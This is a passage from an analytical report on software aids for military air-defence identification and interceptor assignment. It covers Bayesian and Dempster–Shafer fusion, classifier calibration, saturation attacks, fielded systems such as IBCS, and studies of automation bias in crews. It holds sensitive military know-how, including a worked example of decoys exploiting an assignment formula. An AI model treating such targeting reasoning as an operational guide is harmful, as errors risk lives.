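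The same aircraft gets three different labels, depending only on how the software treats one missing reply.

The losses are a military judgement that software can't make. If the officers defending a carrier consider a missed enemy five times as bad as a mistaken shot, the loss for wrongly labelling a contact "friend" rises to 500. The expected loss for "friend" at 9% is then 45, and the recommendation changes to "unknown". Bodenmüller's system has separate loss tables for different alert states and for contacts that enter a ship's self-defence zone. The loss for "unknown" also rises as time runs out, since the crew eventually has to decide whether to fire.

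Software can also give a partial answer. Farrell suggests reporting only as much detail as the evidence supports, so a contact that could equally be any of three types of fighter is labelled "fighter". This is more useful than guessing the type or giving no label.

Stroscher and Schneider built a prototype of the NATO process for a German air-control centre and ran it on simulated and live data. They reported that imprecise starting figures caused no problem as long as known sensors contributed something. This seems inconsistent with the example above, where changing only the prior from 1:50 to 1:5 raises the result from 55% to 92%, though their finding may hold when the evidence is very strong. They also noted that live data behaves differently from what the specifications suggest. Bodenmüller writes that secrecy prevented him from publishing significant results, but that the identifications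 matched what military operators expected. Agreement with operators is a weak test, because they can share the same mistaken expectations.

### Fixed rules, Dempster–Shafer methods and learned classifiers

The oldest alternative to Bayes' rule is a fixed rule, such as "if a contact is silent, fast and inbound, label it hostile". This is quick, but it treats contacts just above and just below its speed threshold very differently, and it gives a missing reply the same weight whether or not conditions make missed replies likely. The Patriot criteria that matched a Tornado were fixed rules. Such rules are still useful as a fallback, and Bodenmüller recommends them when the expected losses are too close to decide between labels.

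**Dempster–Shafer methods** let software assign some weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. A weak signal might put 0.3 on "friend", 0.1 on "hostile" and 0.6 on "either". *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), an Australian defence report, calls the weight that directly supports "friend" its belief (here 0.3) and the weight that does not contradict it its plausibility (0.9). The wide gap between the two shows an operator that the software has little evidence. Splitting the 0.6 evenly would give a single figure of 60% friendly and hide this. In an example from *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015), "friend" has a belief of 0.16 and a plausibility of 0.73, and the single figure is about 40%.

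The Australian report says an advantage of these methods is that they don't need precise priors, which helps when nobody knows what is in the area. But a crew that knows friends outnumber enemies by 50 to 1 should use that knowledge. If it started from even odds instead, it would conclude from the evidence in the example that the contact was 98% likely to be hostile.

Dempster–Shafer methods can also give badly wrong answers when sources conflict. Farrell retells a well-known counterexample about two doctors, which can be adapted to aircraft. Suppose one sensor reports a 99% chance of a fighter and a 1% chance of a helicopter, while another reports 99% for an airliner and 1% for a helicopter. Helicopter is the only type to which both sensors give any chance, so under the standard combination rule the contact is certainly a helicopter. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the software takes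 the numbers literally.

Farrell's preferred method, the transferable belief model, keeps the conflict in the result instead of removing it by rescaling. It gives the helicopter 0.01% and puts the other 99.99% on "none of these". This is much better than confidently identifying a helicopter, but it's still an odd conclusion, because it is more likely that one of the sensors is wrong or that they are detecting two different aircraft.

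Bayesian software can avoid this problem by allowing for faulty reports. If each sensor has a 5% chance of producing a meaningless report, and the three aircraft types are equally likely beforehand, the result is 49% fighter, 49% airliner and 2% helicopter. An operator can then see that the two sensors disagree and that one needs checking.

Researchers are still proposing repairs to the standard rule, as in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026). In *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, Brodzik and Enders (2011) found a case in which the rule gives a different result from ordinary probability theory, and concluded that users should not generally read its results as probabilities. This matters if the rules of engagement require a particular level of confidence. The methods can also be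 slow, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added type of target. Bodenmüller's example list of 12 types of air target has 4,096 groups.

The choice between the two methods may matter less than the debate suggests. In *Application of Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence to the correlation problem*, Morelli and DeSimone used both to match reports to tracks in a simulation and got identical decisions in the cases they examined. Matching reports to tracks is a simpler problem than identification, but in the example of the silent contact, one wrong assumption about the IFF equipment moved the result by 46 percentage points, and Dempster–Shafer software that treated the broken equipment as reliable would also produce a misleading result.

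**Learned classifiers** are most useful for evidence that people can't easily turn into rules, such as camera images. Bodenmüller's system uses a neural network as part of its image recognition and combines the result with the other sources in a Bayesian calculation, so the network can influence the identification without deciding it alone.

However, a classifier's score is not automatically a probability for the contact on the screen. Suppose that engineers trained a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and friendly aircraft, and that it gives a contact a well-calibrated score of 90%. This corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, starting from even odds. If friends actually outnumber enemies by 50 to 1, the odds are 9 to 50, and the contact is only 15% likely to be hostile. A display that showed the raw 90% would be badly misleading, even though the classifier had worked exactly as designed. (A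 classifier can also be wrong or manipulated, which a later section covers.)

### Showing the crew what conflicts

Krüger and Kratzke (2009) argue in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification* that the crew needs to know how far it can rely on the result. A probability near 50% could mean that there is hardly any evidence or that two strong sources contradict each other. The crew should look for more evidence in the first case and find out which source is wrong in the second.

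Bodenmüller's system compares every pair of sources and flags a conflict if one makes an identity very likely and the other makes it very unlikely, or if they strongly favour different identities. It also compares the combined evidence with the prior, which could warn a crew that its expectations are out of date. The system then displays the conflict or alerts the operator.

Deciding what counts as a conflict is difficult. Krüger and Hirschhäuser (2009) compared several methods of detecting conflict with an expert's judgment of when sources disagree. Such a comparison can help engineers avoid alerts that operators would find trivial.

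For the silent contact, a display could list the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Effect on the odds of hostile | Condition of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Expected traffic | 1 to 50 | Set before the mission |
| No IFF reply | × 20 | Equipment not tested for two hours |
| Course towards the ship | × 3 | Radar working |
| "Suspect" label from another ship | None | Based on the same missing reply |

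The software could also show that the contact would be only 6% likely to be hostile without the IFF evidence. An operator would then see that the estimate depends almost entirely on one untested piece of equipment, and that the quickest useful step is to query a known friend. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes Horizon, a naval demonstration program with several of these features. Horizon could combine evidence from sources that depend on each other, automatically discount some of it, and explain its results to navy personnel without technical training.

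A conflict can also be evidence about the equipment. If the contact's track goes back to the carrier's deck, it's almost certainly a friend, and its silence is a reason to suspect the IFF. Software that only multiplied all the evidence together would identify this jet correctly but would still give IFF silence full weight when assessing the next one.

A crew with 49 seconds can't read a list like this for every contact, so the software should probably show the full list only for contacts the crew might fire at.

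### Project Overwatch

On 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026), the maker of the F-35, announced that it had tested a learned classifier aboard a fighter in flight at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In the test, called Project Overwatch, the model identified ambiguous emitters (sources of radio signals, such as radars and communication systems) and put an independent identification on the pilot's display. Lockheed Martin says this was the first time a tactical AI model had done so in flight.

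After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters. They retrained the model to recognise the new class within minutes and loaded the updated version for the next flight. US Air Force analysts currently study unfamiliar signals and send updated data files to aircraft around the world, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts*. This can take months for older aircraft, but only hours for a growing number of systems. Lockheed Martin's figure of minutes isn't directly comparable, because it covers only the retraining. A few minutes also leave little time to check whether the new version still recognises the emitters that the old one could recognise.

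All this comes from the maker, whose announcement reports that the model resolved ambiguities but gives no accuracy figures. Breaking Defense called the release "sparse on details" and confirmed that the company had paid for the project itself. The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) noted that the nearby test range has equipment that imitates many air-defence systems, which makes it a convenient place for such a test. It was unclear whether the tool would become part of the F-35's planned upgrades.

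"Independent" presumably means that the model identified emitters separately from the jet's existing software. But if both use signals from the same antennas, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a separate radar, and fusion software that counted them as two sources could repeat the 96% mistake. It is also easier to identify a radar's type from its signal than to identify its owner, so the signal can't distinguish friend from enemy when both use the same equipment. To judge how well the model would aid combat identification, outsiders would need to know its false-hostile rate and how often it labeled emitters "unknown" when they were missing from its training data.

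## How can software help when many threats arrive at once?

In a saturation attack, an enemy sends so many missiles, drones or decoys at once that the defence can't handle each of them in time. Software can sort the tracks and assign interceptors much faster than people can, but its plan depends on the tracks being identified correctly.

### How a mass attack wears down a defence

Ukraine's air force reported that Russia sent 728 attack drones and decoys and 13 missiles against the country on 9 July 2025. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American think tank on air power, gives the combined total, 741, as the number of drones, so it probably counted the missiles as drones. The difference matters because stopping a missile usually takes a much more capable interceptor than stopping a slow drone. The targets were spread across the country, so no single crew faced all 741 drones and missiles.

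When many threats arrive at once, the crew's attention runs out first. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to check a track and choose a weapon, and five new tracks appear every minute. The operator clears three a minute, so the backlog grows by two. After ten minutes, 20 tracks are waiting, and the operator won't get to the last of them for nearly seven minutes.

Grigoraș and Mușat write in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that operators of current counter-drone systems, including one of the US Army's most advanced, examine each track and activate each weapon by hand. They argue that this leaves less attention for identifying aircraft, but they did not measure any crew's workload.

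The defence can also run out of interceptors. The Mitchell Institute puts the cost of a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia uses most, at about $35,000, and cites a Ukrainian count of 6,900 Russian drones in September 2025. The United States has ordered production of the PAC-3, a Patriot interceptor that costs several million dollars, to rise from around 600 to about 2,000 a year. A full year's output at the higher rate would cover less than a third of the drones counted that month. Ukraine therefore builds cheap interceptor drones, and President Zelensky said in November 2025 that he expected production to reach 600 to 800 a day by the end of the month.

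An attacker's drones don't have to be reliable. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who buys the US Army's missiles and air defences, said in CSIS's *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026) that an enemy could build 500 drones in a garage and still do devastating damage if only 200 worked.

An attack that gets through can make the next one harder to stop. On 27 March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, injuring more than ten American service members and destroying an E-3 radar aircraft, according to the Mitchell Institute. Losing such an aircraft gives defenders less warning time.

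### Grouping, filtering and ranking

A display with 40 separate drones is easier to read if software shows them as three formations. *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence for Detection and Response* (Volkov, Brechka et al., 2026) compared two standard ways of grouping tracks by speed, altitude and direction. K-means sorts all the tracks, including any stray ones, into a preset number of groups. DBSCAN groups tracks that have enough close neighbours and leaves the rest ungrouped. In simulated drone swarms, DBSCAN was 89.2% accurate at separating out unusual objects, compared with 81.6% for k-means.

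The unusual object in a group may be the one that matters most. If a friendly jet crosses a drone formation and the software adds it to the group, an operator who labels the group hostile also labels the jet hostile.

Filtering reduces the number of alerts. If GPS interference affects 20 aircraft in one area, software can replace 20 spoofing alerts with a single one for the area. It can also move routine traffic into the background. The Australian company AOS claims that its software checks every track against databases and live information, and points operators to those that behave unexpectedly. Such a filter can miss an attacker that keeps to an airway until the last few minutes, because its track looks routine until then.

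The remaining threats need an order. Distance is a poor guide, as three invented tracks show:

| Track | Distance | Closing speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 6 km | 50 m/s | 120 s |
| Ballistic missile | 150 km | 1,500 m/s | 100 s |
| Cruise missile | 24 km | 300 m/s | 80 s |

The drone is the closest threat but arrives last. Time to impact is a better measure than distance, but the crew most needs to know how long it has left to launch. In the earlier example of a low-flying missile, the crew had 49 seconds to launch although the missile was 92 seconds away. Once that deadline has passed, the software should suggest a shorter-range weapon.

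Software must also estimate what each threat is likely to hit. This is fairly easy for an unguided rocket, because physics determines its path after the engine burns out. Israel's Iron Dome uses such a prediction to ignore rockets headed for open ground. Volkov and colleagues count this filtering as AI, but calculating where a rocket will land doesn't require a learned model. The targets of drones and cruise missiles are harder to predict because these weapons can turn. Lozano told CSIS that manoeuvring ballistic missiles are hard to intercept partly because defenders aren't sure where they are going.

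The software can then combine the values of a drone's possible targets into one value for the drone. If the drone is equally likely to hit a power station that officers value at 10 or a depot they value at 2, the drone's value is 6. The target values are military judgements, like the numbers in the loss table for identities.

### Which interceptor goes to which threat

Engineers call the next step the weapon–target assignment problem. The software looks for the plan that minimises

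expected loss = sum over all threats of (value × chance of surviving every interceptor assigned to it).

Take three threats with values of 10, 6 and 2, and four interceptors that each succeed 70% of the time. If the misses are independent, a threat has a 30% chance of surviving one interceptor and a 9% chance of surviving two. Here are four of the possible plans:

| Interceptors for the threats worth 10, 6 and 2 | Expected loss |
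|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.08 + 6 + 2 = 8.1 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.27 + 1.8 + 2 = 4.1 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.9 + 0.54 + 2 = 3.4 |
| **2, 1, 1** | **0.9 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 3.3** |

No other plan has a lower loss than two, one and one. A program can find this plan by repeatedly placing the next interceptor where it prevents the most loss. The first goes to the threat worth 10 and saves 7, the second goes to the threat worth 6 and saves 4.2, and the other two save 2.1 and 1.4.

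This shortcut can fail when the interceptors differ. Suppose launcher A has a 90% chance against a threat worth 10 and an 80% chance against one worth 8. Launcher B has a 70% chance against the threat worth 10 and can't reach the other. The shortcut assigns A's interceptor to the bigger threat because that saves an expected 9. B can then only add a second shot at the same threat, and the expected loss is 8.3. If B takes the bigger threat and A the smaller one, the expected loss falls to 4.6.

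As the number of interceptors and threats grows, checking every plan soon becomes impossible. Thirty different interceptors can be assigned to 20 threats in about 10³⁹ ways, so software often uses a good plan that it can find in time, which may not be the best one.

The basic formula also assumes that nothing comes after this attack. The fourth interceptor in the example saves only 1.4, so the crew should keep it if it would probably save more against the next wave. A crew with time to fire one interceptor, check the result and fire again only after a miss has the same 91% chance of stopping a threat as a crew that fires two at once, but it uses an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of 2. Threats that arrive together often leave no time for this.

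An enemy can exploit the formula with decoys. If the only threats are those worth 10 and 6, the best plan puts two interceptors on each, and the expected loss is 1.4. If the enemy adds two drones without warheads that look exactly like the smaller threat, the best plan for what is on the screen puts one interceptor on each of the four tracks. The expected loss from the real weapons then more than triples, to 4.8.

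### The best plan for the wrong picture

If the third track, the one worth 2, is a friendly jet on its way home, the two, one and one plan is still optimal for the picture on the screen, but that picture is wrong. The crew has a 70% chance of shooting down its own jet. The interceptor fired at the jet should have gone to the second threat, so the expected loss from the two real threats is 2.7 instead of 1.4.

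The software can't notice this if it receives only the label "hostile". It should receive the probability behind the label and a cost for hitting a friend. If p is the probability that the track is hostile, a shot reduces the expected loss only if

value of the threat × p > cost of hitting a friend × (1 − p).

If shooting down the friendly jet counts as a loss of 20, the track worth 2 must be at least 91% likely to be hostile before a shot makes sense. For a threat worth 10, the minimum is 67%. The silent contact from the previous section, at 55%, would fall below both minimums.

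However, this formula becomes dangerous when the threat's value is very high. If officers assign a value of 200 to a missile heading for an aircraft carrier, the minimum drops to about 9%. The software would then recommend firing at a contact that was nearly ten times likelier to be a friend than an enemy. The jets returning to the carrier beside the Gettysburg were in a similar position. Commanders should therefore set a minimum standard of identification that the optimiser can't lower, however valuable the threatened ship is.

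Grigoraș and Mușat propose a similar division, in which people keep authority over identification while software chooses and carries out the response to confirmed threats. They go too far in calling the automated part "completely free of human error", because the software still acts on a person's wrong identification.

### What fielded systems do

Public descriptions of fielded systems often use the word AI without saying which kind of program does what.

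On Aegis warships, the crew can enter "doctrine statements" before a fight. These are fixed if-then rules that govern how the system labels tracks, when it alerts the crew and, if the captain allows it, when it engages. The method current versions use to divide interceptors among many threats is largely secret.

**IBCS**, the US Army's new command system for air defence, connects radars and launchers that used to work separately, so a battery can fire at a target that only another unit's radar has detected. These connections address the isolation of the Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. They should also reduce how often two units waste interceptors on the same target, according to CSIS's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, says the system finds the most effective weapon for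 each threat and saves advanced interceptors for the hardest targets. Williams, a technical director in the Army office that runs the programme, does not explain whether the system uses rules, optimisation or machine learning to choose the weapon.

In a 2020 flight test, IBCS combined data from several radars into one continuous track for each of two targets, a ballistic missile and a stand-in for a cruise missile, according to ASDNews' *IBCS Successfully Engages Advanced TBM and Cruise Missile* (2020). A saturation attack would involve far more targets. The Army later tested the system more thoroughly, with simulations, live aircraft and three missile flight tests between August 2021 and October 2022. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, judged these tests adequate in *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* but kept the results secret. It also told the Army to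 fix the deficiencies listed in its classified report and to keep developing more realistic simulations.

Earlier public results show how hard the work is. In a 2016 trial, DOT&E found that soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the people who had authority over identification and engagement. The system failed every six to eight hours on average, while the standard for entering the trial was 31 hours between failures. In a 2020 trial, DOT&E saw preliminary signs of better reliability.

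An assignment program is useless if the launcher can't read its output, and connecting equipment remained a problem in 2026. Lozano told CSIS that systems their makers called interoperable did not work together on the battlefield, so soldiers waited while engineers rewrote software. The Army then brought companies together in Colorado to exchange data between their systems, and moved this work to a permanent laboratory in Alabama. Lozano now sends any company offering an AI fire-control program to the laboratory first.

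In Ukraine, the Sky Fortress network uses thousands of cheap microphones to pick up the sound of drone engines. Its software combines the reports into tracks for mobile gun crews. The system helps detect drones and warn of them, but people still choose the targets. Volkov and colleagues describe Ukraine's use of AI in air defence as local and still being adapted.

| System and function | Kind of software |
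|---|---|
| Aegis: labels and alerts by preset criteria | Fixed logic |
| Iron Dome: where a rocket will land | Physics calculation |
| IBCS: one track from several radars | Sensor fusion, probably with statistical filters |
| IBCS: best weapon for each threat | Not public |
| Sky Fortress: recognising drone noise | Probably machine learning |

### A simulation of the whole sequence

Jones and colleagues simulated one threat at a time and left multiple engagements to future work. Volkov and colleagues, at Ukraine's air force university in Kharkiv, simulated a fuller defence that combined image recognition, track grouping, threat classification and central control of weapons. They ran 18 scenarios with varying visibility and electronic interference, including one that paired a drone attack on a command post with GPS spoofing.

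The system took 2.1 seconds on average from detecting a target to sending its coordinates to a weapon. It detected the attack in time and stopped it from reaching its target in 15 of the 18 scenarios. The best classifier was 93.8% accurate, and the false-alarm rate was 5.6%. Central control raised the probability of interception by 12–15% over traditional command. The study gives no starting probability, so this increase could be relative or in percentage points. From a base of 60%, the probability would rise to about 68% if the increase is relative, or to about 74% if it is in percentage points.

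The image-recognition model was up to 94.3% accurate in ordinary conditions but 86.7% accurate in fog and rain. Retraining it on new examples brought its average accuracy back to 91.5%.

These figures are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a real defence. Volkov and colleagues trained them on synthetic data and public collections of aerial photographs. The largest collection, DOTA, shows objects from above, including parked planes, ships and tennis courts, while an air-defence camera points up at a small object against the sky. They acknowledge that they ran no field tests.

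The simulation also did not model the misidentification of civilian aircraft, the mistake that matters most in the shootdowns, so the 5.6% is not a false-hostile rate. Like the simulation by Jones and colleagues, it could not count a fast shot at an airliner as a failure.

### Where language models fit

Lozano's reputation for caution about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, goes back to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025). The article reports that these models can't yet reason about space or follow a battle in real time and give a soldier a plan to act on. That is the reporter's wording, and the article calls them "language learning models". Lozano's quoted remark was broader: "in the near-term, we continue to wait for technology to completely catch up".

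He still supported using AI in air defence. Seven months earlier he had told Defense News that the Army wanted more AI-enabled fire control (*Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025), and in the Defense One article he urged companies to help build it.

Others have reported the same weakness more directly. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands an Army air assault brigade, said language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, a military system built on generative AI, lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Both cases concern planning, where staff have hours, rather than fire control. Language models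 have improved quickly since 2025, so these judgements may be out of date.

A short optimisation program would be a better tool for assigning interceptors than a language model, even one with better spatial reasoning. The program solves the example with four interceptors almost instantly and gives the same answer every time. A language model may be slower and give different answers to the same question, and an operator can't easily check its arithmetic in 49 seconds. Caballero and Jenkins (2024) list hallucination (confident false output) and deliberate manipulation among the risks of using language models in national security. They see more promise in combining the models with decision theory and Bayesian reasoning.

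In air defence, a language model could read airspace notices, flight schedules and messages between units, and point out what conflicts with the air picture, while other software does the calculations. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, a model that found the strike jets' new orders and linked them to the returning tracks might have prompted someone to check. The model should show the original message alongside its summary, because a flight plan invented by the model could be as harmful as a missing one.

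Lozano also expects AI to let the Army run its engagement centres with fewer people. That could cancel out much of the benefit, because if software halves the work and the Army halves the crew, each remaining operator is as busy as before. A smaller crew would also have fewer people to notice a mistake, as the officer on the Vincennes did when saying the contact might be an airliner. Defense One pointed out that people who have left the surveillance to AI must catch up on the battle before they can make a decision. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is more critical than ever as the military makes extensive use of AI, and that surveys are often the only way to do so.

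## Do people decide better with these aids?

The last premise in the argument for decision support is that crews make better decisions when they have the software's results. To test this, researchers have to give people hard cases to decide with the software and count their mistakes, rather than test the software alone. Few have done this with trained air-defence crews. According to *Trusted Partners*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, defence research has concentrated on technical features meant to earn trust and has paid less attention to how people and machines work together.

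### The Navy's display for crews under stress

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how experienced officers coped with difficult simulated missions on the displays of the time. The officers mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, confused climbing with descending, and attached one track's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

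The researchers then built a display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who decide whether to fire. They wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to these two, so the display mostly rearranged data the ship already had. One part plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so nobody had to remember them. Another showed the planned responses and when each was due. A third listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, including what was still unknown and what an officer would have to assume to accept the assessment.

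Eight expert teams tried an early version in a simulator. Each ran two scenarios with the new display and two without it, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous tracks arriving in a short time. At set moments, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts.

With the display, the teams identified more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario. It made no real difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. The teams were also more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. They issued about as many warnings as without the display.

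This is good evidence that a display can help a crew notice what matters. The study compared each team with itself, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The simulation had only medium fidelity, but the officers were experienced and had too many tracks and too little time, as they might in a real attack.

Morrison and colleagues did not report how often the teams fired at friendly or neutral aircraft. A display that prompts a crew to defend itself sooner could save the ship, or it could lead the crew to shoot down an airliner, and we can't tell which from the published measures. The officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid mistaken engagements, but that was only their opinion, and observers recorded them looking mostly at the track summary, the height profile and the planned responses.

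### Adding training to the display

The programme's last experiment combined the display with training. In *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002) tested 96 Navy officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams used standard simulator screens. In the other eight, the captain and the tactical action officer had the new display, and the whole team took courses in decision-making and teamwork. The researchers could not assign officers to the two groups at random.

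They scored each officer with a measure they called efficiency:

efficiency = (team's performance − officer's workload) / √2

Both quantities are in standard deviations from the average, and the officers rated their own workload. A positive score means the team did well for the effort the officer reported.

| Role | With display and training | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Captain and tactical action officer | 0.199 | −0.315 |
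| The other four | −0.049 | 0.081 |

All six members of a team share one performance score, so any efficiency gap between roles under the same condition must come from workload. The scores therefore don't show that the display made the two senior officers perform much better. Multiplying the efficiency gaps by √2 converts them to workload gaps. In teams with neither the display nor training, the two senior officers reported a workload 0.56 standard deviations above that of their colleagues, while in teams with both, they reported one 0.35 standard deviations below. Averaged over all six officers, efficiency was slightly higher with the display and training (0.03) than without them (−0.05).

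The experiment therefore mainly shows that the package made the senior officers' work feel lighter. That is still useful, because an officer with attention to spare is more likely to hear a colleague say that the contact might be an airliner. But the senior officers in the standard teams shared one screen, while those with the new display had one each, which may explain part of the difference.

The package also helped more with late actions than with timely ones. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these teams worked more deliberately, taking longer but getting more right. That trade-off would be good in a tense patrol with minutes to spare, but poor against the low-flying missile in the earlier example, where the crew had 49 seconds to launch.

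This comparison cannot separate the effect of the display from the effect of the training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, an earlier plan for the experiment by Johnston, Paris and Smith, mentions five pilot teams that had the display without the training, but the later analysis compares only teams that had both with teams that had neither. The training took about five and a half hours, so it could easily have had its own effect. Raters who did not know which teams had been trained gave the trained teams better marks for exchanging information and communicating.

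*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) applied a similar measure to 28 American soldiers in two teams. Each team drove and fought with simulated combat vehicles on ten missions, and in half of them used software that suggested when to switch tasks. With the software, efficiency rose from −0.70 to 0.00 in one team and from −0.27 to −0.07 in the other. Commanders benefited much less than drivers and gunners, the reverse of the Navy's result.

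The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Navy gave its display only to the senior officers, while the Army's software served everyone. Two teams is a very small sample, and they differed in how well their members already knew each other. The researchers also measured performance by how quickly a team finished its mission, so, as with the simulations described earlier, a team that hurried past a mistake would have scored well.

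### An aid that could recognise only friends

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied a combat-identification aid for soldiers on foot. A device on the rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown". As with IFF, a missing reply doesn't prove the person is an enemy.

In one experiment, 24 people did a simulated shooting task with and without a decision aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured response bias, which is how readily a person shoots, regardless of how well they can tell friend from enemy.

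The right amount of bias towards firing depends on what share of the people the aid calls "unknown" are enemies. Suppose 80% are, and that shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of an enemy, so a soldier should hold fire only if what they see favours a friend by more than 4 to 1. If only 60% are enemies, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and much weaker signs of a friend should be enough to hold fire.

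Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out. This supports telling users how reliable each source is. But the participants faced only one kind of evidence in a simulated ground fight, while an air-defence crew would have to combine several reliability figures for many tracks.

A reliability figure can also go out of date. A figure from peacetime trials would have misled the Gettysburg's crew on the night their IFF was failing.

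### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did when it trusted a system that had labeled a Tornado jet a missile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as a crew might if its software classified an attacker as routine traffic.

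The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects a machine's sound advice in favour of their own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the Vincennes as an example and write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the airliner. That slightly overstates the system's role, because the crew labelled the aircraft. They labelled it wrongly and disregarded correct data from the system.

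A designer who pushes users away from one of these errors may push them towards the other. People also stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

A more accurate aid can lead to worse decisions if its users become less vigilant. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 70% of those errors, leaving 3% of final answers wrong. If a better aid is wrong in only 4% of cases but its users catch just 10% of the errors, 3.6% of final answers are wrong. With a larger improvement in the aid or a smaller loss of vigilance, the final error rate would fall, so a buyer needs to measure the crew and the aid together.

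### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The largest experiment on this question used members of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports results from 9,000 adults, a thousand each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy.

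Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, and then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change their minds, but on average one round in nine had no advice. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

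Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. They switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. They also relied more on advice when they had done badly in practice. People who got all five practice rounds wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people knew about AI, combining their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. After they allowed for age, education and other factors, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete beginners distrust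 AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge have learned its limits.

The upper end of that curve is less certain than it looks because few participants scored that high. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching also isn't the same as automation bias, since a person who drops a wrong answer for a right one has used the aid well. Another result fits the theory better. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those who knew more about AI were more likely to switch in the right direction.

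Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about air defence. First, the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so with two possible answers it was right only about half the time, no better than a coin toss. The experiment can therefore show when people follow advice, but not whether good advice improves their decisions.

The participants were also barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser who claims to have trained for it. A trained operator has more knowledge of their own to check the advice against. The time limit was realistic, but the participants had no radar track, no IFF, no crew and no danger to face.

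### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate error rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, don't overlap.

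The cadets therefore very probably resisted bad advice better than this comparison group. The reason is much less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets all attended one American institution, while the public came from nine countries. The public also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, although Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap makes little difference. Only 45% of the invited cadets took part, and they may have been keener than the rest.

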